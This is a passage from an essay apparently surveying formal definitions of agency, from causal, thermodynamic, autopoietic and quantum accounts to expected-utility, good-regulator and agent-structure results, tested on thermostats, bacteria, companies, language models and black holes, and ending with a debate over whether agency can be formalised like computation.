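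The definition does handle cases that the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares descriptions of a system's actual behaviour, handles poorly. A single choice between left and right already has such a short description that a goal can't shorten it. And a method that looks only at what a system does may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The definition can also distinguish AlphaGo's policy network from a program that makes the same moves by searching ahead. If someone changed the scoring and gave the searching program the new rules, its moves would change, while the network would play as before until someone retrained it.

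The same reasoning applies to thermostats. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, for programs that learn from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy once it is frozen.

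*E. coli* would presumably be classified the same way as the thermostat. It turns when the food moves, but it is applying the same policy to a new observation. If aspartate began to signal poison, a single bacterium would keep swimming towards it, and only its descendants might evolve to do otherwise. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, account for this by allowing adaptation to happen at different speeds. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. But if the agent is the bacterium together with its ancestors and their environment, it extends far beyond the cell membrane.

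The verdict also depends on how one writes down the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example with the same causal structure as the mouse's. It contains an agent only when mechanism variables are included, although the two versions are essentially the same model. The paper avoids this problem by working in ordinary causal models, and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour. This removes the arbitrary choice but returns to something like Dennett's intentional stance.

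MacDermott and colleagues accept some of this dependence. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn because it makes the grass green. If his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around the garden. They also hold that agency varies along at least eight dimensions, including how many options a system has, how quickly it adapts and how consistently it pursues one goal. AlphaGo is more consistent than a person but has far fewer options, so it isn't clear that systems can be ranked from less to more agentic.

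### Information a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to use physics to identify a system's goals without a list of utilities. They start from what the system needs to know to keep existing. They object to theories that assign a goal from outside, because the information then has meaning for the scientist rather than for the system. They also reject theories based on natural selection, which make the meaning of a frog's perception depend on how its ancestors caught flies. Such theories can't cover a robot or a newly made protocell.

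Let X be the system and Y its environment, with states x₀ and y₀ at the start. The mutual information between them measures how much the state of one reveals about the other:

I(X₀; Y₀) = Σ p(x₀, y₀) log [p(x₀, y₀) / (p(x₀) p(y₀))]

To test whether any of this information matters, we scramble it. We keep the same systems and the same environments but pair them at random, which replaces p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀) p(y₀). Then we let both versions run until a later time τ and compare how well the system has lasted. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this "viability" by negative entropy. Entropy, S, is low when a system stays within a few of its possible states, as living things must, and high when it could be in almost any of them. The value of the information is

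ΔV = S(X_τ after scrambling) − S(X_τ without scrambling).

The paper's three examples are rocks, hurricanes and birds that hide food. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year, so ΔV is close to zero. ΔV is also close to zero for hurricanes, which are no more likely to die out within an hour if we move them to other stretches of warm ocean, even though a hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a constant flow of energy. But birds moved to unfamiliar forests can't find their stores and are more likely to die.

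We can calculate ΔV for the birds using invented numbers. Each bird has hidden its food in the east or the west of its forest, with equal probability, and remembers which, so it holds one bit of information. Suppose that a year later a living bird is in one of 4 equally likely states (2 bits of entropy), while a dead one has decayed into one of 1,024 (10 bits). If nobody moves the birds, they all survive, and the entropy is 2 bits. After scrambling, half of them look on the wrong side and starve. The entropy is then 1 bit for whether a bird is alive, plus ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 bits for its exact state, which makes 7 bits, so ΔV is 5 bits.

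Birds also know things that make no difference to their survival. To exclude these, Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider partial scramblings, which blur some differences between environments and leave others intact. They look for the scrambling that destroys the most information without reducing viability. The information left is the meaningful part. In their example, a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, and only the bit that gives the location of its food is meaningful.

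*E. coli* stores little about its surroundings but keeps measuring them, so in such cases the scrambling applies to the information that flows in at each step. A normal bacterium would do worse without that information. A mutant that sensed food and swam away from it would do better without it, so ΔV would be negative. By this measure, "it looks for food" describes something about the mechanism of the individual cell, whereas under the test with changed consequences the phrase probably doesn't describe the individual cell.

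Using the measure still requires choosing the division between system and environment, the timescale and the initial probabilities. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing them to maximise the meaningful information, which might allow researchers to search for agents in a physical system without first dividing it up. This is the most direct answer to the boundary problem among these definitions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist also chooses the viability function. They defend their choice of entropy by arguing that it makes sense for any physical system, that survival is a condition for almost every other goal, and that researchers might some day derive viability from the system's own dynamics.

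Negative entropy is a crude measure of survival, though. A person and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would count as having survived. Many things also pursue goals without preserving themselves. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so its information about the intruder shortens its life. If we take the hive as the system instead, the information helps it survive. AlphaGo is a harder case, because its information about the board does nothing to keep its hardware running. If we count AlphaGo as an agent, we have to treat survival as one goal among others, even if it is the most common one.

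### Norms that come from the system

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, make self-preservation part of the definition. An agent for them is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. It has to meet three conditions:

- Individuality. It distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry. It is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
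- Normativity. It regulates this activity according to norms.

Abel and colleagues later argued that each of these conditions needs a choice by an observer. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the system meets them through its own activity instead. A cell keeps building the membrane that separates it from the water around it, and it soon ceases to exist if it stops. It drives its own motors, unlike a dust grain carried by a current. Some of what it does is better or worse for the cell itself, since it can fail to maintain itself and die. Ohmura and colleagues explain that individuality has to come from within because, if one agent had to draw another's boundary, we would have to ask who drew the first agent's boundary, and so on forever.

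Barandiaran and colleagues regard even minimal protocells as genuine agents, and they don't restrict the definition to living things. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency from such cells up to human autonomy. He argues that self-maintaining systems have their own kind of causality, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

The reply to Abel and colleagues works better for boundaries than for norms. A cell has a membrane and makes it, and these facts are as objective as any in biology. Counting the cell's death as a failure is a further step. A candle flame also maintains itself, by melting the wax it burns, and few people would say that a flame does something wrong when it goes out. Barandiaran and colleagues require adaptive regulation, which presumably excludes the flame, but then much depends on exactly how one defines regulation.

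Simon McGregor complained that this definition of agency is hard to formalise and proposed returning to the intentional stance. Ohmura and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Baltieri and Suzuki, which found that none of three bodies of theory, including dynamical systems theory, met all the requirements. So the three conditions remain a sharpened informal account, and no one has shown that a formal definition matches it.

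### Rules that change themselves

Two recent proposals look for agency in the internal structure of a mechanism and criticise accounts that leave the matter to observers. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems by how they turn an input I into a response R:

| Class | Rule, apart from noise | Example |
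|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) | A simple thermostat |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] | A memristor, whose resistance depends on past voltages |
| III | R_t = T_t[I_t], with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

A Class I system scales its input and has no memory. In Class II, the response can depend on past inputs, but the rule T stays the same. In Class III, each response changes the rule that will apply to the next input. Kagan and colleagues propose that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency. They simulated the three devices in the table and plotted each device's output against its input. The thermostat produced two fixed groups of points, and the ordinary memristor retraced the same loop. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted because its rule was changing.

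They give two reasons for looking inside a system. First, behaviour can mislead, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards. Second, they argue that if agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, it is a property of that perspective and not an objective feature of the system.

But their own classes depend on how one describes a device. Kagan and colleagues place the ordinary memristor in Class II because the form of its rule is fixed, even though its response changes with its internal state. The adaptive memristor's rule also has a fixed form if we count its sensitivity as part of its internal state. Any Class III system can be redescribed as Class II in this way, with T_t as part of the state and G as part of an unchanging rule. Floridi made the same observation about learning software, whose rules change from a user's point of view but not from that of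 someone who reads the code. Kagan and colleagues also put "classical on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's name for on/off control. The criterion can be useful once people agree on what to count as a rule, but it still depends on the choice of frame.

Ohmura and colleagues want to explain how an action can begin inside a system instead of passing on an earlier push from outside. They aim to explain the highest of their levels of agency, which is being the true origin of one's acts. They object that prediction doesn't reveal mechanisms. This objection is partly fair when applied to the test with the mouse, because the test shows that the mouse's rule responds to consequences but not how the mouse does this.

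Their own account begins with a problem about higher-level causes. Let x be the detailed physical state of a brain and X = b(x) some higher-level property of it, such as an average. Suppose the next physical state depends on both, so that x_{t+1} = p(x_t, X_t). Substituting b(x_t) for X_t gives

x_{t+1} = p(x_t, b(x_t)) = p′(x_t),

and X has dropped out. It did no work that the physical state wasn't already doing.

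To avoid this, Ohmura and colleagues add a list of symbols that specifies an equation, and a separate law that governs how the list changes. Suppose networks of neurons carry out two functions, X and Y, and the list specifies XY = YX, meaning that the order of the functions should make no difference. A feedback process adjusts the connections until the equation holds. When the list changes to a different equation, the adjustment starts again. The action starts when the list changes, and they identify the law that governs the list with the "I".

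But the list has to be stored physically, perhaps as charges in a memory chip. If we include those charges in the physical state, one set of physical laws covers everything, and the same substitution makes the higher level redundant again. Ohmura and colleagues regard such hardware details as inessential to agency, but the redundancy argument was about the whole physical state. Their conditions may also be too easy to meet. A heating controller could have two instructions, "keep the bedroom as warm as the hall" for the day and "keep the bedroom cooler" for the night, and a timer that switches between them. It has discrete instructions with a law of their own, and feedback that carries them out, so by this account the timer would contain something very like an "I". Ohmura and colleagues concede that it isn't yet clear how a system could determine meaningful goals for itself.

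### Agency in a quantum world

A definition of agency can exclude some kinds of physical system. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, assume that an agent must be able to build a model of its surroundings, use the model to predict the result of each available action, and reliably perform the best one. They argue that no purely quantum system can do all three.

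"Purely quantum" here describes a system that evolves smoothly by the laws of quantum mechanics, without measurements or the constant outside disturbance that physicists call decoherence. Decoherence drives large objects towards a stable set of states, such as those with a fairly definite position. A purely quantum system in a purely quantum environment has no such preferred set.

Building a model means copying information, and quantum mechanics limits copying. A qubit can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩ or a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine copies the two basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what they do to the basic states settles what they do to combinations. So the machine turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

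α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩,

whereas two real copies would be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + βα|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These agree only if α or β is zero. No machine can therefore copy every unknown state.

An agent can't copy an unknown state from its environment. It could take the original, but then that state is no longer in the environment to act on. Even with one state in its memory, the agent needs another copy for every action it tries out. It can't reuse the same copy by undoing each trial before running the next, because undoing a trial erases the result.

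Imperfect copies don't help much. If M copies are made from one original, each has an accuracy of at most (2M + 1)/(3M). This limit is 5/6 for two copies and 0.70 for ten, and it falls towards 2/3 as M grows. A state picked at random would have an average accuracy of 1/2.

Adlam and colleagues then allow the agent unlimited perfect copies, but the choice itself still fails. Suppose the agent wants to bring a qubit to |0⟩ and can either leave it alone or flip it. It tries each option on a separate copy and uses the two results to control what happens to a third. This works perfectly when each result is a clear success or failure. When the results are combinations of success and failure, linearity makes the agent carry out a mixture of both actions instead of the better one. For the state √¾|0⟩ + √¼|1⟩, leaving the qubit alone gives a 0.75 chance of passing a test for |0⟩, and deliberating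 first lowers that chance to 0.625.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but one can deny several of them, most obviously the definition of agency. That definition requires an agent to compare imagined futures, which neither a thermostat nor a bacterium does, and Adlam and colleagues don't claim that it is the only concept of agency. So their argument doesn't apply to a system that only regulates itself to stay alive.

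Another objection is that an agent need not compare options by running each of them. A fixed rule from inputs to actions needs only one calculation, and a quantum system can carry out such a rule exactly. They reply that a table of good responses would be far too large for a complex environment, and that a system without a model would handle new situations badly. This is convincing about real animals, but it depends on limited resources, so it is a weaker argument than the theorem about copying. One might also accept an agent that chooses well more often than not. The four circuits they tested had an average accuracy of about 2/3, which is better than chance, and they leave open whether a better design could be more accurate.

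The premise about the environment matters most. If the agent knows in advance that its environment is in one of a fixed set of distinguishable states, it can copy those states perfectly and meet all three conditions. Decoherence gives people such an environment, so the result doesn't imply that we are exceptions to quantum mechanics. It supports the narrower conclusion that deliberation needs information one can copy freely. Turing's clerk needs the same thing, since a person who could read each symbol only once and never write it down again would struggle to do long division.

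### Whether agents do more than compute

Some writers go further and hold that agency involves something no Turing machine can do. The ideal agent AIXI is uncomputable because it weighs every computable environment at once. No physical agent can do that, so AIXI's uncomputability is little evidence that physical agents can do more than a Turing machine.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that organisms are not algorithmic, because an algorithm starts from symbols and rules that someone has already fixed, whereas an organism has to discover which features of its surroundings matter to it. Even if he is right, their behaviour could still be computable. Astronomers can compute a planet's orbit although the planet isn't following an algorithm. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of *E. coli* wouldn't need a list of what is relevant to the bacterium, because it would track all the molecules.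 Showing that an organism's behaviour is beyond Turing machines would require finding a process in the cell that no simulation can match to any desired accuracy, which would be a discovery in physics.

A weaker version of the claim, that computing what an agent does is not enough to be one, is more plausible. It holds if agency consists in maintaining oneself, as Barandiaran and colleagues argue, because a simulated cell doesn't metabolise anything. Agency would then be different from computation, but this wouldn't enable agents to compute anything more. The claim is less plausible under definitions like that of Kenton and colleagues, which a program can satisfy as well as a mouse can.

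Undecidability doesn't establish autonomy, although another argument holds that a system is the real source of its behaviour if no method can predict from outside what it will do. Undecidability already arises for ordinary Turing machines, since no machine can tell in general whether another will halt, so it can't show that agents are more than machines. It also isn't enough for autonomy. A program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes may be impossible to predict except by running it, yet it isn't pursuing anything in its surroundings. Undecidability doesn't seem necessary for autonomy either, because it concerns infinite families of questions, while a single bacterium's behaviour over its short life is finite and some table would predict it correctly. Predicting a complicated system may take as much work as the system itself does, but this concerns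 the effort of prediction, not whether prediction is possible, and it applies to the weather too.

The physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that conscious understanding depends on uncomputable processes in the brain, which he linked to the collapse of quantum states. To conclude from the theorem that a person surpasses a given formal system, we must also assume that the person can recognise the system's unprovable sentence as true, which requires knowing that the system is consistent. Nobody is in a position to know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician.

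Even if Penrose were right, his argument would be about understanding, which *E. coli* doesn't need to be an agent. An uncomputable event in the brain would also matter to a decision only if it left a trace that the rest of the brain could use. Adlam and colleagues raise this difficulty for the theory that Penrose developed with Stuart Hameroff, in which an experience is the collapse of a quantum state. The state left after the collapse can go into memory and deliberation, but different experiences could have left the same state, so it isn't clear how the uncomputable part could affect what the person does.

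## Whether agency could have a thesis of its own

A thesis about agency modelled on the Church–Turing thesis would be a claim of this form:

A system is an agent, in a stated informal sense, if and only if it satisfies the formal definition F.

The informal sense of "agent" would have to be made more precise, as that of "effective method" was, because the everyday word also covers estate agents and cleaning products. Finding F is one aim of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. *Defining agents*, a web page on the field's research problems, describes this aim as finding a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and, if so, where.

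For computability, half of the thesis was easy to establish, since a person can obviously do whatever a Turing machine does. For agency, both halves are in doubt. If the formal definition is "maximises some utility function", a rock satisfies it without being an agent. If the definition requires comparing imagined futures, a bacterium fails it, though many people would call a bacterium an agent.

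F also has to be applied to a system with a chosen boundary and observables, and those choices can change whether the system counts as an agent. A defensible thesis would therefore be that, for any given boundary and observables, F and the informal sense of agency agree about the system.

The equivalence proofs of the 1930s gave the Church–Turing thesis much of its early support. Four results about agents might play a similar part.

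### Preferences and expected utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem in the 1940s about preferences among lotteries, that is, among options whose results are partly a matter of chance. They assumed four things:

- Completeness. For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
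- Continuity. If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. If A is better than B, then a lottery that gives A or C is better than one that gives B or C with the same chances.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if each result can be given a number, called its utility, so that better lotteries always have higher expected utility. The proof shows how to find these numbers. Suppose someone's best holiday is the sea (utility 1) and their worst is staying at home (utility 0). If they find the mountains exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the sea and a 30 per cent chance of staying at home, the mountains have utility 0.7. An even chance of the mountains or home then has an expected utility of 0.35.

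This theorem holds in both directions, but it relates preferences to numbers, and a thesis about agency has to start from systems. We can credit even a rock with preferences that meet all four conditions, by saying that it prefers whatever it does to everything else.

The conditions are also too strict for people. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the opposite,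 so no utilities fit both. Defenders of the conditions usually reply that the conditions are standards for choosing well. That may be right, but many people don't meet these standards, so meeting them can't be what makes those people agents.

Leonard Savage extended the approach in the 1950s. From a person's preferences among actions, he derived both a utility function and a set of probabilities, which can be read as the person's beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that such beliefs might be fitted even to a system that acts at random, so they don't show that the system has learned anything about its surroundings. They add that Savage's derivation requires a complete ranking of the available actions, whereas a policy shows only which action ranks first.

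### Regulators and models

The next candidate connects success with having a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system's state, where the state and the response together produce an outcome. They counted a regulator as successful if it minimized the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. They concluded that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must have a structure that matches the system's.

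They proved the weaker claim that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Its responses are therefore a function of the states, and they called this function a model.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability. One regulator heats a building on cold days, cools it on hot days and does nothing on mild days. The building is always comfortable, so the entropy of the outcome is 0. Another regulator burns the building down whatever the weather. The outcome is always ash, so its entropy is also 0. The second regulator is simpler, so it is better by the theorem's standard, and its "model" of the weather has a single state.

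In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth thinks the good regulator paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper, because making a model normally means reconstructing a system's variables. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* also criticizes the paper's misleading claims and unclear statement of the result. Richens and colleagues don't consider a regular response to each state meaningful evidence of a model, since the response could be the same for every state.

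The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's whole state, but agents with bodies usually see only part of their surroundings and have to rely on memory (*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, 2026). In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that covers these agents. They showed that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input. This holds even if the system is regulating its own internal state.

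Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer supplies the model and that the model may be trivial, as it would be for the regulator that burns down buildings. So the theorem shows that a successful system can be interpreted as having a model. For a thesis, we would also need to infer agency from that interpretation, and a trivial interpretation can't support the inference.

### What competence requires

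Richens and colleagues assume a stronger kind of success and reach a stronger conclusion. Their environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can see. Every state is reachable from every other, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and there are at least two actions. The agent is a rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charging station, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth.

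They call an agent competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving any goal of that depth or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They impose no conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's policy alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ such that

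|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens 30 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, by having the door open at most r times in 100 pushes or by having it open more than r times. The robot's choice of action reveals which of the two it is trying for. "More than r" is the better bet until r reaches 30, when "at most r" becomes better. A perfect robot switches at exactly that point, so anyone watching its choices as r increases can work out that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

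For the same door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. With n = 10,001 it is about 0.007. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But for an event with probability 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent can be quite competent and still know almost nothing about rare events.

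Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that break the method's assumptions. They trained these agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

A second theorem shows a limit of this result. If an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, its choices, even when optimal, give no information about the probabilities. A thermostat that responds only to the present temperature is at least close to this case.

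The main theorem shows that competence requires information, but the converse is false. A weather-forecasting program contains a model and pursues no goal. "Contain" also has a weak sense here, since Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table that listed a good action for every goal and history would also be competent, and the same procedure would extract a model from it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses another limit, the assumption that the agent sees everything. The competence condition remains demanding because it requires a system that can take on many different goals, and *E. coli* has more or less one.

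### From behaviour to structure

A result showing that agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal structure would help a thesis about agency most, but none exists yet. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, asked in 2019 whether the implication holds, and *Agent structure problem* classes this as a "pre-formal conjecture". The goal in the best-known version, Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), is to show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states, it very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Thomas Kwa, another researcher, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof or disproof.

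Wentworth defines a search process as a part of a system that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range, and returns a solution. The rest of the system interacts with it only through that problem and solution. Wentworth gives "zero credit" to results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and the good regulator theorem, because they show only that a system behaves as if it had some structure. Wentworth would also reject a proof that assumes an environment without hidden states, which rules out the main theorem of Richens and colleagues.

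If someone proved such a result without the "very probably", it could complete a squeezing argument like Smith's for computability:

has a model, a search process and goals ⊆ agents ⊆ robustly steers the world

The missing theorem would put everything on the right inside the class on the left, and all three classes would be the same. But both of the steps shown here are doubtful. Alex Flint, commenting on Wentworth, points out that a general planning program running on a home computer, connected to sensors and motors, could do nothing of interest because it is too slow. It has the structure but doesn't steer anything, so it belongs to the class on the left and not to the one on the right. Wentworth's problem also concerns competent systems, but informal agency doesn't require competence, since a person who fails at everything they try is still an agent.

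The missing theorem would also have to deal with things that steer without planning. A pathogen can steer a whole population towards coughing, and a program can steer thousands of computers by waiting a day and then taking them over. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, replied that this steering isn't robust, because immune systems and security patches would soon defeat the pathogen and the program.

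Flint's other objection is harder to answer. One agent might first work out what the world is like and then search for a plan. A second agent could instead keep a rough plan and repeatedly sample some possible worlds, weight them by how well they fit the evidence, and adjust the plan slightly. In the long run it reaches the same plan as the first agent, but it never stores a best model of the world. If that is right, good behaviour can't imply separate parts for modelling and planning. Flint notes that the second agent generally needs more computation, so a theorem might still hold for efficient agents.

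Alex Altair led a small team that tried to state the problem exactly. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes taking a class of policies and a class of environments, running every policy in every environment, discarding the policies that do badly, and asking how much agent structure the remaining ones must have. The environments have to be varied because in mazes without loops, for example, "keep to the left wall" always succeeds but shows no interesting agency.

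Look-up tables are the main obstacle, because a table can copy any agent's behaviour for a limited time. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 20 steps needs 10²⁰ rows. Altair therefore limits the length of a policy's description, which excludes the tables, but the limit must allow at least one true agent. He hopes that the minimum amount of agent structure rises as policies run for longer, do better and have shorter descriptions, though he would find a disproof equally exciting. He doesn't call this a conjecture, because "agent structure" and most of the other terms are undefined.

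None of these four results proves that two existing definitions of agency are equivalent. Several of the definitions cannot be equivalent, because they classify the same systems differently.

### Five test cases

The table applies seven definitions to five systems. The verdicts in bold come from the authors or, for the black hole, from one of Wentworth's commenters. The others come from applying the definitions and are open to dispute.

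| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Company | Language model | Black hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: a goal gives the better description | **borderline** | borderline | yes | yes | no |
| Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous, adaptable | no | yes | **yes** | only in a loop | perhaps |
| Kenton and colleagues: would change its policy if its actions had other effects | **only with its designers** | only with its ancestors | yes | unclear | no |
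| Kolchinsky and Wolpert: information about its surroundings helps it survive | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Barandiaran and colleagues: regulates itself to sustain itself | no | yes | perhaps | no | no |
| Wentworth and Altair: has a model, a way of planning and goals | no | no | yes | unknown | **no** |
| Foster: generates new courses of action as it runs | no | no | yes | **only in a loop** | no |

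The last definition comes from Foster (2026), who distinguishes executing a policy from generating one in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. A controller that restarts failed servers executes a policy that somebody wrote beforehand, and so does one that adjusts its own settings within a fixed scheme. An agent generates its policy by working out what to do from its goals, memory and observations. A language model by itself only turns prompts into responses, but when it runs in a continuing loop with memory and tools, Foster counts the whole system as an agent. He is writing about computer systems, so applying his distinction to bacteria and companies stretches it.

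It is hard to tell whether language models pass Kenton and colleagues' test. The researchers generally don't count a trained policy as an agent once it is frozen, and a language model's connections don't change while people use it. But if we tell the model that a button now does the opposite of what it did before, it may well stop pressing it. We can call this a change of policy or the same policy responding to a new observation. The case resembles both the bacterium, which fails the test, and the go program that searches ahead, which passes.

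One can ask whether a collective, such as a company, is an agent or only its members are. *Hierarchical Agency* says it has no satisfactory answer, but suggests using Dennett's three stances to check whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. For companies, it often does. For example, we can predict that an airline will raise its fares when fuel becomes more expensive, even if we don't know who works there.

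The black hole example comes from a comment on Wentworth's post. A black hole steers distant matter into a small range of states, yet it consists mostly of vacuum and has no model or search process. It therefore satisfies Wentworth's premise but not his conclusion. One possible fix is to require that the system's actions depend on the situation it starts from, as a commenter proposed for the similar case of a nuclear bomb. Floridi and Sanders's conditions may count the black hole as an agent for the same reason as the river. It responds to what falls in, theory predicts that it radiates without any stimulus, and its growing mass changes how it affects the next object.

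The definitions differ most sharply on the bacterium and the language model. The two based on survival and self-maintenance include the bacterium and exclude the language model. Foster's excludes the bacterium and includes the language model once it is in a loop. People could settle the open questions about calculation in several reasonable ways and still get the same functions, but each way of settling what counts as an agent gives a different class of systems. Anyone proposing a thesis about agency would first have to choose which concept of agency it is about.

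### The dispute over the analogy

Some researchers still expect agency to turn out like computation. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so we can study it almost entirely through mathematics. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking their ideas against the world. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have worked out computability theory, because nothing in his life would have led him to the right concepts, but he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have, even without knowing about transistors. Similarly, he believes that decades of living among agents and long discussions with other researchers have given him enough information about agency. He still lacks an understanding of what he already knows, and he doesn't expect experiments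 to provide it.

Agency could be independent of what a system is made of and still have no formal definition. A joke stays the same joke whether someone tells it aloud or prints it, but nobody has a formal definition of a good joke. The independence of agency from material is also controversial. If agency requires a system to maintain itself physically, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, then a simulated cell isn't an agent, and what the system is made of does matter.

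In the comments, one critic objected that computation may be "sort of a one-off", an informal concept that happens to be unusually easy to make exact. The critic argued that people remember the few informal concepts that gained an elegant theory and forget the many that didn't, so comparing agency with computation assumes that agency is one of the few. A commenter who disagreed listed successes of mathematical and philosophical thinking, including information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that scientists had refined the ideas on that list by testing them.

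The same critic asked why Altair didn't test his ideas on humans and existing AI models. Humans are well described as agents in some respects and badly in others, and a theory of agency should identify which. A theory that explained nothing about humans or existing models would be hard to trust about more powerful systems. Altair argues in his essay that experiments on existing models wouldn't help, because the models don't yet display what he is trying to understand. This is harder to defend now that programs like those Foster describes pursue goals over hours or days.

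Another commenter disputed Altair's claim that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. The commenter, who had read Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, said that Turing was trying to solve the *Entscheidungsproblem*, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical method could decide which logical formulas are provable. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version and was happy to have the point raised.

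Turing needed a definition of computability that would support a particular conclusion, that no method exists for solving the decision problem. Critics could judge the definition by checking whether it left out some method, because the conclusion would not follow if it did. Agent foundations aims to make powerful AI systems safer, but it has no single open question that a definition of agency must answer to count as correct.

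Altair also replied that by "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, not every kind of contact with reality. When formulating conjectures, he constantly worries about whether the assumptions match the world well enough. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and he rejects the charge that he studies only idealised superintelligences. But after more than three years of work he doesn't have such a theory yet, so there is nothing to check. This is a fair answer to someone who asks for tests today, but it also means that the analogy with computation is so far a hope about how the work will turn out.

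One commenter had predicted, apparently correctly, that language models would be reasonably good, without further training, at predicting sequences from a distribution that favors patterns that short programs produce. He called the evidence very loose, and it concerns prediction, which is at most one part of agency. Another commenter thought that a theory of agents might resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things and have to observe or simulate others. Observation can also come before theory in that field. For example, biologists found a regular relation between animals' size and their metabolism, and others later derived it mathematically. On the present evidence, the second commenter's view of agency seems the most reasonable.

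Richard Ngo had raised the underlying question in his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which physicists can describe in exact equations, with evolutionary fitness. Biology makes little sense without fitness, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment. Realists, as he used the term, expect intelligence to be more like momentum, while Ngo thought it was more like fitness.

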